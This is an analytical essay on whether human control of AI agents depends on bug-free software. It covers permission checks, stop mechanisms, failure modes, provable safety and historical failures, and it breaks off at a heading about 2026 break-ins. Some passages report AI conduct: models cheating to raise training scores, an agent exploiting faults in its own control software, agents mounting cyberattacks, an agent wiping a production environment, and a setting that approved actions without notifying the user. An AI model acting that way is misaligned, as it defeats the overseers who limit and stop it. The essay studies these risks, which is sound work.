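# Does human control of advanced AI depend on bug-free software?

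## How people control an AI system through software

Human control of an AI system is people's ability to direct it, see what it does, limit what it can do, and stop or change it. People exercise almost all of that control through other programs. Pressing a stop button on a screen, for example, sends a request to a program, and the AI system stops only if that program works. All large software has had bugs, and people's control of an AI system may be no more reliable than the programs they use to exercise it. If so, controlling very capable systems might require better software than anyone has yet produced.

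The worry has become practical because developers now sell *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a company database or a payment account. Kaffes notes in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that when an agent edits a database, sends an email or charges a card, it makes a change in the world that people cannot always undo. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that by September 2026, AI systems from several laboratories had independently mounted cyberattacks on third parties.

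### One request, from instruction to effect

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to pay this month's supplier invoices. The agent has two parts. One is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and can't pay anyone by itself. The other is the *harness*, the software that wraps the model and lets it act. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model does the reasoning, while the harness runs the tools, keeps the memory, passes messages and logs each step.

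The model receives the bookkeeper's sentence along with other text. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a design common to several mainstream agents, in which the harness first assembles a *system prompt*, a standing text of instructions. Its modules include memory from earlier sessions, directions for using each tool, and rules on safety and policy. So people direct the model through a document that a program assembles.

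The model then produces a text request to use the payment tool, with a payee and an amount. The harness turns this text into an executable call, which in a well-separated design goes through further steps before it reaches the bank. *Agentao* (2026) presents one such harness, which routes every call through a planning phase that puts it in standard form and an execution phase that checks permissions and forwards only approved calls.

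*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical permission check. The user lists rules in order of priority, and the first rule that matches a call determines whether the harness allows the call, refuses it, or waits for a person to approve or edit it. In our example, the firm's rule is that a person must approve any payment of £500 or more. Many harnesses also run the agent's tools in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), sandboxes restrict access to files, outgoing network connections, the running of other programs, and the use of computing resources.

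An invoice for £1,200 now triggers the rule. Under the procedure in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the harness saves a snapshot of the pending call, sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that line of work. If the approver agrees, the harness resumes from the snapshot, so the payment sent is the one the approver saw. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the reasons for it. *SemaClaw* (2026) also lets the user modify the request.

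The terminal agent's harness stores each approval decision with the command, the action taken, the rule that matched and the time. Its other auditing code can run in the background after a tool finishes, so that it doesn't slow the agent down. The quality of such records varies widely. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects, nearly all of them open source, and found that high-assurance audit was rare. Records give people control only if someone reads them. *Oversight* is the part of human control that consists of observing and reviewing what the system does. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it requires a reviewer with usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. When agents produce code and experiments in bulk, time is the first of these to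 run short. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on scaling human oversight to that volume.

The remaining function is stopping the agent. In the loop that *Agents' Last Exam* describes, work normally ends when the model delivers an answer instead of requesting another tool. To end it sooner, a person depends on other code to break the loop, shut down any processes the agent has started, and withdraw its access. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic, could not revoke a folder permission within the app once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it if the user returned to them. Michael and Roesner could only observe these closed-source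 products from the outside, and the products change quickly, so Anthropic may have since closed this gap.

### Training code, weights and the model itself

The bookkeeper never sees two further bodies of software. The first is the training code. A trained neural network consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers, and the training code produces them by running the network on examples, scoring its outputs and adjusting the numbers to raise the scores. The people who write this code choose what earns a high score, but they do not write down what the model will do, and its behaviour can differ from what they chose to reward. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training yields models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes produce more skilful cheating. Developers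 are aiming for *alignment*, the property of an AI system whose aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend.

The other body of software protects the weights through storage, accounts and access rules that control who can copy them. Someone with a copy can run the model in their own harness, where none of the firm's rules, logs or stop buttons apply. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make the same point about chatbots whose developers deliberately publish the weights. The developer generally has no oversight of what others do with the weights, and others can remove the built-in restrictions by further training.

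The model differs from the programs around it because its mistakes can't be traced to a faulty line of code. *AI Is Not Software*, a 2024 essay for general readers, argues that the word "software" misleads people about language models, starting from the point that programmers write ordinary software to do what they have decided it should do. If the agent pays the wrong supplier because the harness swapped two account numbers, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. If it pays the wrong supplier because the model misread an invoice, there is no such line to correct, though the developer can retrain the model and test it again. These tests have become harder to trust, because models distinguish a test from real use more often than they did before, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

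### What counts as a bug

A *specification* states what a program must and must not do. The specification for the firm's permission check is that no payment of £500 or more goes out without a person's approval. A *bug* is a fault in a program that makes it depart from its specification. If the programmer wrote "more than 500" where the specification has "500 or more", a payment of exactly £500 would go out without approval.

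A *vulnerability* is a bug or design weakness that someone can use to make a system do what its owners forbid. Suppose the check reads the amount from the summary line of the invoice, which the supplier fills in, while the bank pays the amount in the full payment order. A dishonest supplier can get a large payment past the check by putting a small figure in the summary line. This is also a bug, because the code departs from its specification, but an outsider can exploit this one.

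With a *misconfiguration* the code may be perfectly correct and a setting or permission is wrong. The firm's administrator, tired of approving the same bills every month, adds a rule that lets through all payments to known suppliers, and puts it at the top of the list. Because the first matching rule decides, the £500 rule never again applies to a known supplier. Something of this kind seems to happen in real organisations. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent, can you undo what it did* recounts a 13-hour outage of one Amazon service after a coding agent wiped a production environment; Amazon put it down to user error and misconfigured access controls, and said that an engineer had granted the agent overly broad permissions. (That is the company's own diagnosis, and a company that makes agents has some reason to prefer it.)

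A *specification error* occurs when a program does exactly what its specification demands, but the specification fails to capture what people need. Suppose a firm's software holds payments above £500 for a person to review, and a supplier splits a £5,000 bill into eleven payments, each below that limit. All eleven go out unreviewed, even though the check has no bug and its settings are right. The owner wanted to limit the total money that could leave the firm without review, but wrote a rule that covered only single payments.

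So "free of bugs" has no meaning without a specification. The line "more than 500" is a bug in this firm's check, but it would be correct in a firm whose policy lets payments of exactly £500 through. *Formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions, has the same limit. A proof attempt would expose the error at £500, but the eleven split payments would still pass a check that had been proved correct. Proofs are also expensive.

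The difficulty is worse for the model, because there is hardly any specification to compare it with. Nobody has written down, in a form that a machine could test, what handling a firm's invoices sensibly means. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* jokes that almost no one in AGI alignment (the effort to align AI of roughly human breadth) says that the most important job is to write the specification. Requiring bug-free software as a condition of control therefore makes reasonable sense for the programs around the model, such as the permission check, but very little for the model itself.

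### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood approach the same mechanisms from the perspective of management and regulation, where they complain that people use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They distinguish the two mainly by time and purpose. Control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent a failure. Oversight happens either afterwards or at the level of policy, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people an incentive to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision", which is close to human control in the broad sense, so their "control" is a narrower term.

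Under this division, the system prompt, the permission check, the approval gate, the stop command and the training that shaped the model are means of control, while the log is a means of oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering a control. For example, an alarm about an odd payment helps if a person can still stop the payment.

Their account also explains why specifications matter so much. They argue that control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who judges in real time what to allow. If nobody can write the limits down, a person has to make those judgments, but some systems, such as the fuel injection in a car, run too fast for that. They name three ways that technical control, which includes sandboxes, programmed constraints and formal verification, can fail: specification gaps, failures of the control system and bypass by an adversary. These correspond fairly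 well to specification errors, bugs and vulnerabilities. Misconfiguration is not on their list, which is odd given how easily the bookkeeper's firm made that mistake.

People who ask for human control don't all mean software controls. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared two online communities concerned with agents. Members of one talked about permissions, execution boundaries and rolling back changes, while members of the other worried about legitimacy and trust. Bugs most directly affect the practical kind of control that the first community discussed.

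### Three claims about bugs and control

People who say that control depends on bug-free software may mean different things, so it helps to know how much software a given promise relies on. Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware and software whose failure could break a security guarantee. For the promise about £500 payments, this includes the permission check and its settings, the program that carries the approver's answer, the store that holds the bank credentials, and the operating system and processor they run on. It excludes the model if the check is a fixed rule, because the rule then applies in the same way whatever the model requests.

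That condition is often not met. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, twelve enforce their rules by fixed code or by asking the user directly. Several of the others let a language model judge whether an action complies, which makes the model part of the trusted computing base, although there is no specification to check it against. They also saw a setting in the Claude chatbot labelled "Needs approval" under which the system sometimes approved an action by itself without notifying the user.

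The *strict claim* holds that human control requires all the software around an AI system to be free of bugs. It would be refuted by a single bug that doesn't take away anyone's ability to direct, see, limit or stop the system. A harness that draws its window a few pixels too wide seems to have such a bug. A defender can narrow the claim to far more capable systems, which might exploit faults that look harmless to people. The critic then has to show that some bugs offer nothing to exploit, however capable the system is. It seems possible to show this, but the argument is no longer trivial.

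The *core claim* is that human control requires a small set of programs to be correct in a few stated respects. Michael and Roesner give it some support by noting that the code which enforces permissions is a relatively small part of any agent, so proving it correct could make the agent much safer. None of the 21 systems has a proof that this code is correct, although eleven have policies written in some formal style. Evidence that people kept control after every program in the proposed set had failed would count against the core claim, because it would show that control did not require those programs. So would evidence that the set cannot be kept small, either because trusting the permission check requires trusting the whole operating system beneath it, or because nobody can state the few respects that matter.

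The *ceiling claim* is that human control is no more reliable than any software for which it has no substitute. If a stop command works 99 times in 100 and people have no other way to stop the agent, they can stop it at most 99 times in 100, however good the rest of the harness is. A counterexample is hard to imagine, because anything that made control more reliable than a program would be a substitute for that program. So I think the claim is close to true by definition.

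How much the ceiling matters in practice depends on how much software has no substitute, which can be tested. A switch that cuts the power is a substitute for the stop command. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts first a more drastic substitute, which is to limit where, when and how AI enters a decision at all. If people had an independent substitute for every program, the ceiling would have no effect. The substitutes need to be independent because of *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. For example, if an operator can reach the power switch only over the same network as the stop command, a network outage makes both unusable.

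## The argument that control is no more reliable than its software

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence, a system superior to humans in all domains, to building a perpetual motion machine. He says controlling one would require people to create "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

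Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break interviews from the same podcast into premises, including those that the speakers left unsaid. For 76% of the conclusions they examined, the supporting argument had at least one unspoken premise. Yampolskiy's was that nobody has ever built complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. Applied to the programs around an AI system, the argument runs roughly as follows:

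1. People direct, see, limit, stop and change an AI system through software.
2. All large software contains bugs.
3. A bug in this software can take away one of those abilities.
4. A capable enough AI system, or a person using one, will find such a bug and exploit it.
5. People cannot recover from losing control of such a system even once.

The conclusion is the strict claim applied to very capable systems. Yampolskiy seems to include the AI in the software that must be bug-free, but a model has hardly any specification, so the premises make more sense when applied to the programs around it.

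The first premise is true of nearly everything our bookkeeper does, though the bookkeeper can also ring the bank. The second is a strong generalisation from experience. According to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a security flaw in Bash, a standard command program on Unix computers, went undiscovered for 25 years. But the generalisation covers only large programs, so it doesn't show that a program of a few hundred lines must contain a bug. The argument would be much weaker if the programs that people can't do without were that small.

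### What a fault does to each function

Whether a bug takes away control depends on what happens when the program fails. Engineers say that a safeguard *fails closed* if its failure blocks the action, and *fails open* if its failure lets the action through. For the agent that pays invoices, typical faults would look like this:

| Function | Example of a fault | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The harness drops a rule when it assembles the system prompt | The agent works without the rule, and its actions go through |
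| See | The logging program crashes | The agent carries on, and nobody has a record |
| Limit | The permission check crashes | The payment waits if the harness treats silence as a refusal, and goes out if it treats silence as consent |
| Stop | The stop request never reaches the agent's loop | The agent carries on |
| Change | An update that withdraws a permission misses sessions already open | The agent keeps the old permission, and its actions go through |

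In the simplest designs, most of these functions fail open. The permission check is different because the harness has to consult it before each action, so the programmer can decide what happens when the check doesn't respond. Programmers can rebuild some of the other functions to work the same way. For example, a harness could refuse to act until the log confirms that it has stored the entry. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe a stop control of this sort, in which a processor needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, and each token soon expires. Whoever issues the tokens can stop the AI by withholding them, and a fault that interrupts the supply stops it too.

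Failing closed has drawbacks. Tegmark and Omohundro note that if hardware destroys part of itself when someone tampers with it, an attacker can disable it by tampering. Failing closed also protects only against faults that the harness can detect. With the "more than 500" bug, the check runs normally, so the harness lets through a payment of exactly £500. So a bug can take away control, but many bugs don't, and the same bug may do so in one design and not in another.

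### Multiplying the parts

Suppose that people need every function to work. If the functions fail independently, the probability that all of them work is the product of their separate probabilities:

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

Engineers call this a *series* system because it fails if any one part fails. If each of the five functions works 99 times in 100, R is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so control fails about one time in twenty. With fifty programs of the same quality, R would be 0.605. For R to reach 0.999 with five functions, each would have to work about 99.98% of the time.

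The formula assumes that people need every function on every occasion, that nothing else can do a failed function's job, that each function either works or fails completely, and that failures are independent. Independence matters little here. All five functions would work 99% of the time if they always failed together, and 95% of the time if no two ever failed at once. Independence matters much more when safeguards back each other up. Whatever the pattern of failures, R can't be higher than the smallest r, which is the ceiling claim in symbols. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a lock-picker's version of this claim, that security is only as good as its weakest link.

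It's less plausible that people need every function on every occasion. On most days the agent pays the right suppliers and nobody has to stop it. If the bookkeeper needs the stop command on one day in 100, and it works 99 times in 100, it fails when needed on about one day in 10,000. The functions also partly back one another up. If the permission check misses a bad payment, someone may still see it in the log and stop it. So 0.951 is too pessimistic for ordinary use.

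Small risks add up over long periods. If people had a 1% chance of losing control each year, they would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for the century that Yampolskiy has in mind. To have a 99% chance of keeping it that long, they would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in 10,000. That standard is demanding, but software with bugs could still meet it if the bugs very rarely led to a loss of control.

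### An opponent who looks for the fault

These calculations assume that faults are accidental. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) explain why that assumption is wrong when somebody wants the system to fail. They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of coded messages that computers use to identify one another and authenticate transactions. These protocols are hard to get right even though they have only about two to five messages. One that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years, and one that Needham himself published with Schroeder in 1978 had a flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen.

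Anderson and Needham explain the 1978 flaw with a trick from postal chess. A weak player plays two grandmasters, white against one and black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. A dishonest party could similarly relay messages between two honest parties and impersonate one of them. Putting the parties' names in the messages fixed the flaw.

This example counts against the hope that small programs will be safe because they are small. It also counts against the strict claim, because the weakness was in the design. Even a flawless implementation of the 1978 protocol would have been insecure. Anderson and Needham also cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters, in which most real security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders.

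Anderson and Needham argue that such protocols are hard because a hostile opponent can alter messages at will. In *Security Engineering*, Schneier describes ordinary reliable software as written for "Murphy's computer", where programs have to cope with random errors and mistakes. Anderson and Needham's "Satan's computer" instead gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

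Suppose a large payment company has a permission check that gives the wrong answer for one input in a billion, and the check handles a million requests a day. If the requests are random, the fault appears about once in 1,000 days, so the company has a 31% chance of seeing it in any given year. Ten million random tests before launch would have had only about a 1% chance of exposing it. The check is excellent by the usual measure, which is how often it gives the right answer. But an opponent who has found the one bad input can send it at any time, as often as they like, and the check won't stop them.

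The opponent's advantage comes entirely from knowing where the fault is. Someone making a million guesses a day would also need about 1,000 days on average to find it. Access to the source code, or skill in analysing programs, shortens the search. An opponent can also wait until a second safeguard is out of service, so failures can no longer be treated as independent.

Like Anderson and Needham's opponent, an AI agent can choose the inputs, because it writes every request that the permission check reads. Their opponent also controls the whole network, which a sandboxed agent ordinarily does not. The agent doesn't need to be malicious to exploit a software fault. If training rewards high scores however the model gets them, as Christiano fears, it can teach the model to use a fault that raises its score.

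The premise that a capable system *will* find the bug is much stronger than the premise that it might. If the control software has 20 exploitable faults and an opponent has an independent 5% chance of finding each, the opponent has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Cutting the faults to 10 lowers this to 40%, and cutting them to two lowers it to about 10%. Each repair helps, even if some faults remain. If the opponent instead has a 99% chance of finding each fault, going from 20 faults to one barely helps, because the opponent still has a 99% chance of finding the last one. Having almost no exploitable bugs is nearly as bad as having many only if the opponent is almost certain to find each one.

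### Whether people get a second chance

Yampolskiy contrasts superintelligence with ordinary cybersecurity, where the victim of a hack can get a new password or credit card. If the loss is human extinction, nobody can patch the bug afterwards. Fridman objected in the interview that there is a big leap from a system doing something unintended to a system destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that today's failures are small because today's systems can do only limited damage, and that the damage will grow as systems become more capable.

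Other researchers reject the premise. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can keep them manageable. They found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI, but disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

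This part of the argument therefore depends on what a system can reach and how quickly it can do damage there, so evidence about bugs can't settle it. The premise is false for the bookkeeper's agent as it stands, because the firm might lose some money but could withdraw the agent and correct the fault. The premise is more plausible for a system that can act on weapons or power grids, or copy itself to computers that its owners don't control. Wherever people can recover from a bug, the strict claim doesn't follow, even if the damage is very large.

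### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro give the most developed version of the argument. In their paper's subtitle, they call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI of roughly human breadth or more. They expect every AGI to be able to break into computers about as well as the best human hackers. They also expect malicious people to get hold of such systems, because anyone can run a model whose weights are public. Safeguards must therefore withstand an opponent who is cleverer than their designers.

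Their response starts from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. A program that checks proofs written in the language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and the proof that the program is safe. They would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and to trust the hardware that runs the checker.

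Tegmark and Omohundro propose that every program on powerful hardware carry a proof that it meets its specification, and that the hardware run only programs with such a proof. Drones, DNA synthesisers and the processors that run AI would check each sensitive action against a formal rule before taking it. The work would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI processors, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They also propose, more controversially by their own account, that the powerful AI programs in use generally not be neural networks. Developers would train a network to learn a task, then extract what it had learned into ordinary code that could be proved to meet its specification.

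Even this programme doesn't require software to be free of every kind of bug. Each proof shows that a system meets "certain formal specifications", so a fault that the specifications don't mention could remain. Omohundro describes the aim similarly in an online comment, as designing systems so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified safety criteria. The thesis requires nearly the same of each program as the core claim does, but it covers far more than a small set of programs and devices.

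The argument that only proof will do begins with Gödel's completeness theorem: if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and will exploit it if it is malicious or controlled by a malicious person.

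The first step holds for an accurate finite description of a machine. In principle one could list every state the machine can reach, and either the list contains an unsafe state or the complete list is itself a proof of safety. Listing them all is impractical, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Still, not having a proof doesn't mean there is a flaw. If the firm's permission check is correct, a proof exists even if no one ever writes it down, and an opponent has no flaw to exploit. Even if there is a flaw, it doesn't follow that anyone will find it, which is presumably why they write "may well".

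Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone writing or checking proofs. But they argue that without proofs, people would have to act on beliefs and evidence about its safety, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate. They say testing cannot guarantee safety because it can reveal problems but cannot show that none remain. They consider training models to match human preferences valuable but inadequate, citing a theoretical result that any such process that weakens unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts.

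This is a strong case against relying on tests and training when the opponent is very capable. It is a weaker case that control is impossible without proof, because people can be in control without being certain of it. If a firm's permission check happens to be correct, it limits the agent's payments even when managers have only test results to go on, although those results don't give them a good reason to risk the company on the check.

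Tegmark seems to allow for less than certainty. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) says that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary and that harm should be impossible. Yet the law he proposes there would ban AGI without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least", and he compares this to requiring drug companies to supply figures on side effects. The joint paper also calls for research on proving that the probabilities of bad outcomes fall below specified limits. Proving a limit of one in a million would be an extraordinary achievement, but some risk would remain.

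### Versions from 2024 to 2026

An essay from August 2024, also called *Provably Safe AI*, comes closer to the strict claim. It predicts that powerful AI will rapidly replace today's "flawed and insecure codebase" with provably correct programs, and calls doing the same for hardware a much larger project. *A benchmark for vericoding* starts from a similar hope, that AI will soon make bug-free software much cheaper.

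In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) assume a worst-case opponent, an AI that wants a catastrophe, has the full design and source code of every component, and can identify every vulnerability. Such an AI would find any exploitable bug in a necessary safeguard. They also argue that people are too slow to substitute for software, because a person needs at least a tenth of a second to begin a physical action, while a processor core can execute billions of instructions in a second.

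But Wang and colleagues' design allows for faults in the AI itself. They place a simple rule-enforcing program on a separate device between the AI and the machinery it commands, and their guarantees mainly cover that program and the platform that protects it. They assume that attacks come only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that would be sufficient if fully enforced. The supplier who split a bill into eleven payments shows that the second assumption is a large one.

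Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, make a milder case. They expect agents to become too fast and too numerous for people to observe more than a small part of what they do, and they warn that agents might exploit vulnerabilities in the systems they run on. They recommend proofs of selected properties, such as a limit on how much data an agent can send to outside networks, but say that proof "cannot eliminate all risks". The leaders they consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security, and such proofs ninth. The authors disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) likewise adds monitoring and redundant safeguards to its account of provable safety.

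Two works question whether the proof the argument demands is possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) leaves open whether people could have hard assurances about a superintelligent agent or only probabilistic ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a system general enough to count as AGI, or the safety of any adequate verifier for it. Even if that is right, a rule that holds payments of £500 or more is much simpler to certify than a general AI.

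### From the ceiling to zero bugs

The strict claim follows from the ceiling claim only if control must be perfectly reliable and every bug makes it less reliable. Whether control must be perfectly reliable depends on the disputed forecasts about opponents and second chances, but it is false that every bug makes control less reliable.

Some bugs are in code that doesn't run in practice. Suppose the bookkeeper's harness has faulty code for converting payments into yen, but the firm pays only in pounds and has switched the feature off. No request reaches the faulty code unless an opponent can switch the feature back on. Other bugs take effect without weakening control. A check that wrongly holds payments of £499 for approval slows the bookkeeper down, but it doesn't release any money. It may still do harm indirectly if the staff get so tired of it that they turn the check off. The bug that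 lets exactly £500 through matters less if the bank enforces its own daily limit.

A defender of the strict claim can reply that nobody knows in advance which bugs are harmless. A clever opponent might combine two trivial bugs into a serious one, so the only safe policy would be to remove every bug. Yampolskiy makes the related point that defenders have an infinite surface to protect, while attackers need only one exploit.

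This reply is strong when all the programs share one computer and one set of privileges, but engineers can change that arrangement. If the program that draws the harness's window runs on a separate machine, with no bank credentials and no way to alter the permission check or forge an approval, then no bug in it can send a payment, alone or in combination with others, and engineers can establish this without knowing what bugs it has. Anderson and Needham gave much the same advice in 1995, warning against bringing more application code inside the security perimeter than absolutely necessary.

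Tegmark and Omohundro's own proposal depends on this kind of separation. The AI that writes the programs and proofs may be full of faults, or even hostile, because a sound checker will reject any invalid proof. People have to trust the specification, the checker and the hardware beneath it, but they can leave a vast amount of other software untrusted. So the most ambitious version of the argument supports the core claim and gives a reason to doubt the strict one. The proposal works only if nothing outside the trusted part can alter it, and on an ordinary computer the operating system can alter any program it runs.

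## Cases in which control failed or held

Accidents and near misses show how faulty software has affected people's control. One test for each case is whether the outcome would have been different if every program involved had met its specification, while the settings, the people and the specification itself stayed the same. In four of the ten cases below, the outcome would have been at least partly different.

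### Faults in the code

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is probably the best-known case of software that killed people. In lecture slides on the case, Feitelson counts 11 machines in the United States and Canada and six known accidents between 1985 and 1987, in which massive overdoses killed or seriously injured patients. He traces the accidents to *race conditions*, faults in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

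The machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within about eight seconds, part of the program could miss the correction because it was still setting the magnets. The machine would then fire the strong beam with no target in the way. Operators became more likely to trigger the fault as they got faster at typing.

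Another fault involved a counter that the program increased by one on each pass while the machine was being set up. The program checked the position of the beam equipment only when the counter wasn't zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could fire with the equipment out of place. AECL, the manufacturer, later corrected this by having the program store a fixed nonzero number instead of adding one.

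Correct code would have prevented the overdoses these two faults caused, but hardware could have prevented them too. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same typing fault but did no known harm to patients, because independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam from firing when its parts were in the wrong position. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, so patients were no safer than the program, which fits the ceiling claim. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

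The operators were also a poor substitute. The machine showed them frequent error messages, most harmless and nearly all cryptic, and they could resume treatment by pressing one key. During an overdose in Texas in 1986, the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator could not hear or see the patient. She took the error message for a routine fault and pressed the key, and the machine delivered a second overdose.

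AECL's first diagnosis was also wrong. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the failure, suspected a switch, and redesigned the parts around it. The company then claimed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) call the accidents "fairly unique" in having involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents came from specification errors, which are errors in the software's requirements, such as omissions and conditions that the designers had mishandled.

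Coding errors can also affect the training of an AI system. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, using people's ratings of its writing. A second network learned to predict the ratings, and training adjusted GPT-2 to earn high predictions. To keep the writing natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training aimed to maximise

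r − βd

where r is the predicted rating, d measures the drift, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Then, while reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, because the model would also have earned a reward for drifting. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, so that training in effect maximised −r − βd. The model went on writing fluent English while aiming for the lowest ratings it could get. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it had to continue.

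Correct code would have prevented this failure. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like the cord Toyota workers pull to halt a production line, so that any rater could stop a run that was going wrong. The damage was limited to one wasted training run, but it would have been smaller if the raters had been able to stop it.

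A more recent fault may have affected people's ability to see what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If the code that scores the model during training can also see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the scoring code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (the scored attempts the model learns from). The same error affected two earlier models.

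Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the reasoning down. One test was more reassuring. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it didn't appear to rely on a hidden code in the wording. However, the error mostly affected training on office tasks and using graphical interfaces, along with a small set of science and mathematics environments, so a mathematics test covers little of the affected training.

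The safety research organisation Redwood Research was less forgiving, arguing that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after an earlier technical error of the same kind, which affected far fewer episodes. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also lists a case involving the older Opus 4 model, which it puts down to miscommunication. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) Bug-free code would have prevented the exposures caused by technical errors, but not one caused by miscommunication.

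### Correct code and a wrong specification

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and the program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The program largely did what Boeing had specified. The specification let it act on a single sensor, although the plane carried two, and do so again each time the pilots corrected the plane. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. A proof that the code met this specification would not have prevented either crash. Boeing fixed the problem by changing the specification. The program now compares both sensors and acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too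 high.

Boeing's software did contain a bug in the ordinary sense. Boeing had meant every plane to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on planes with an optional display. A working warning might have helped the crews understand what was happening, but it would not have stopped MCAS from acting.

On the day before the first crash, another crew flew the same plane with the same software and the same faulty sensor. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail surface and landed safely. In the second crash, the crew also switched off the motor. This stopped MCAS from moving the tail surface, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the surface back by hand.

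People kept control during the Soviet false alarm of 1983 even though the warning system failed. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

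This counts as a bug if the designers had required the system to distinguish sunlight from missiles. If they never considered sunlight at that angle, it was the kind of omission that Leveson and Turner describe. Better software would have spared Petrov the decision, but it would not have changed the outcome, because he relied on evidence that the satellites didn't supply. Still, Petrov later said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false, and an officer more inclined to trust the computer might have passed it on as real. People above that officer would still have had to decide whether to launch.

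### The break-ins of 2026

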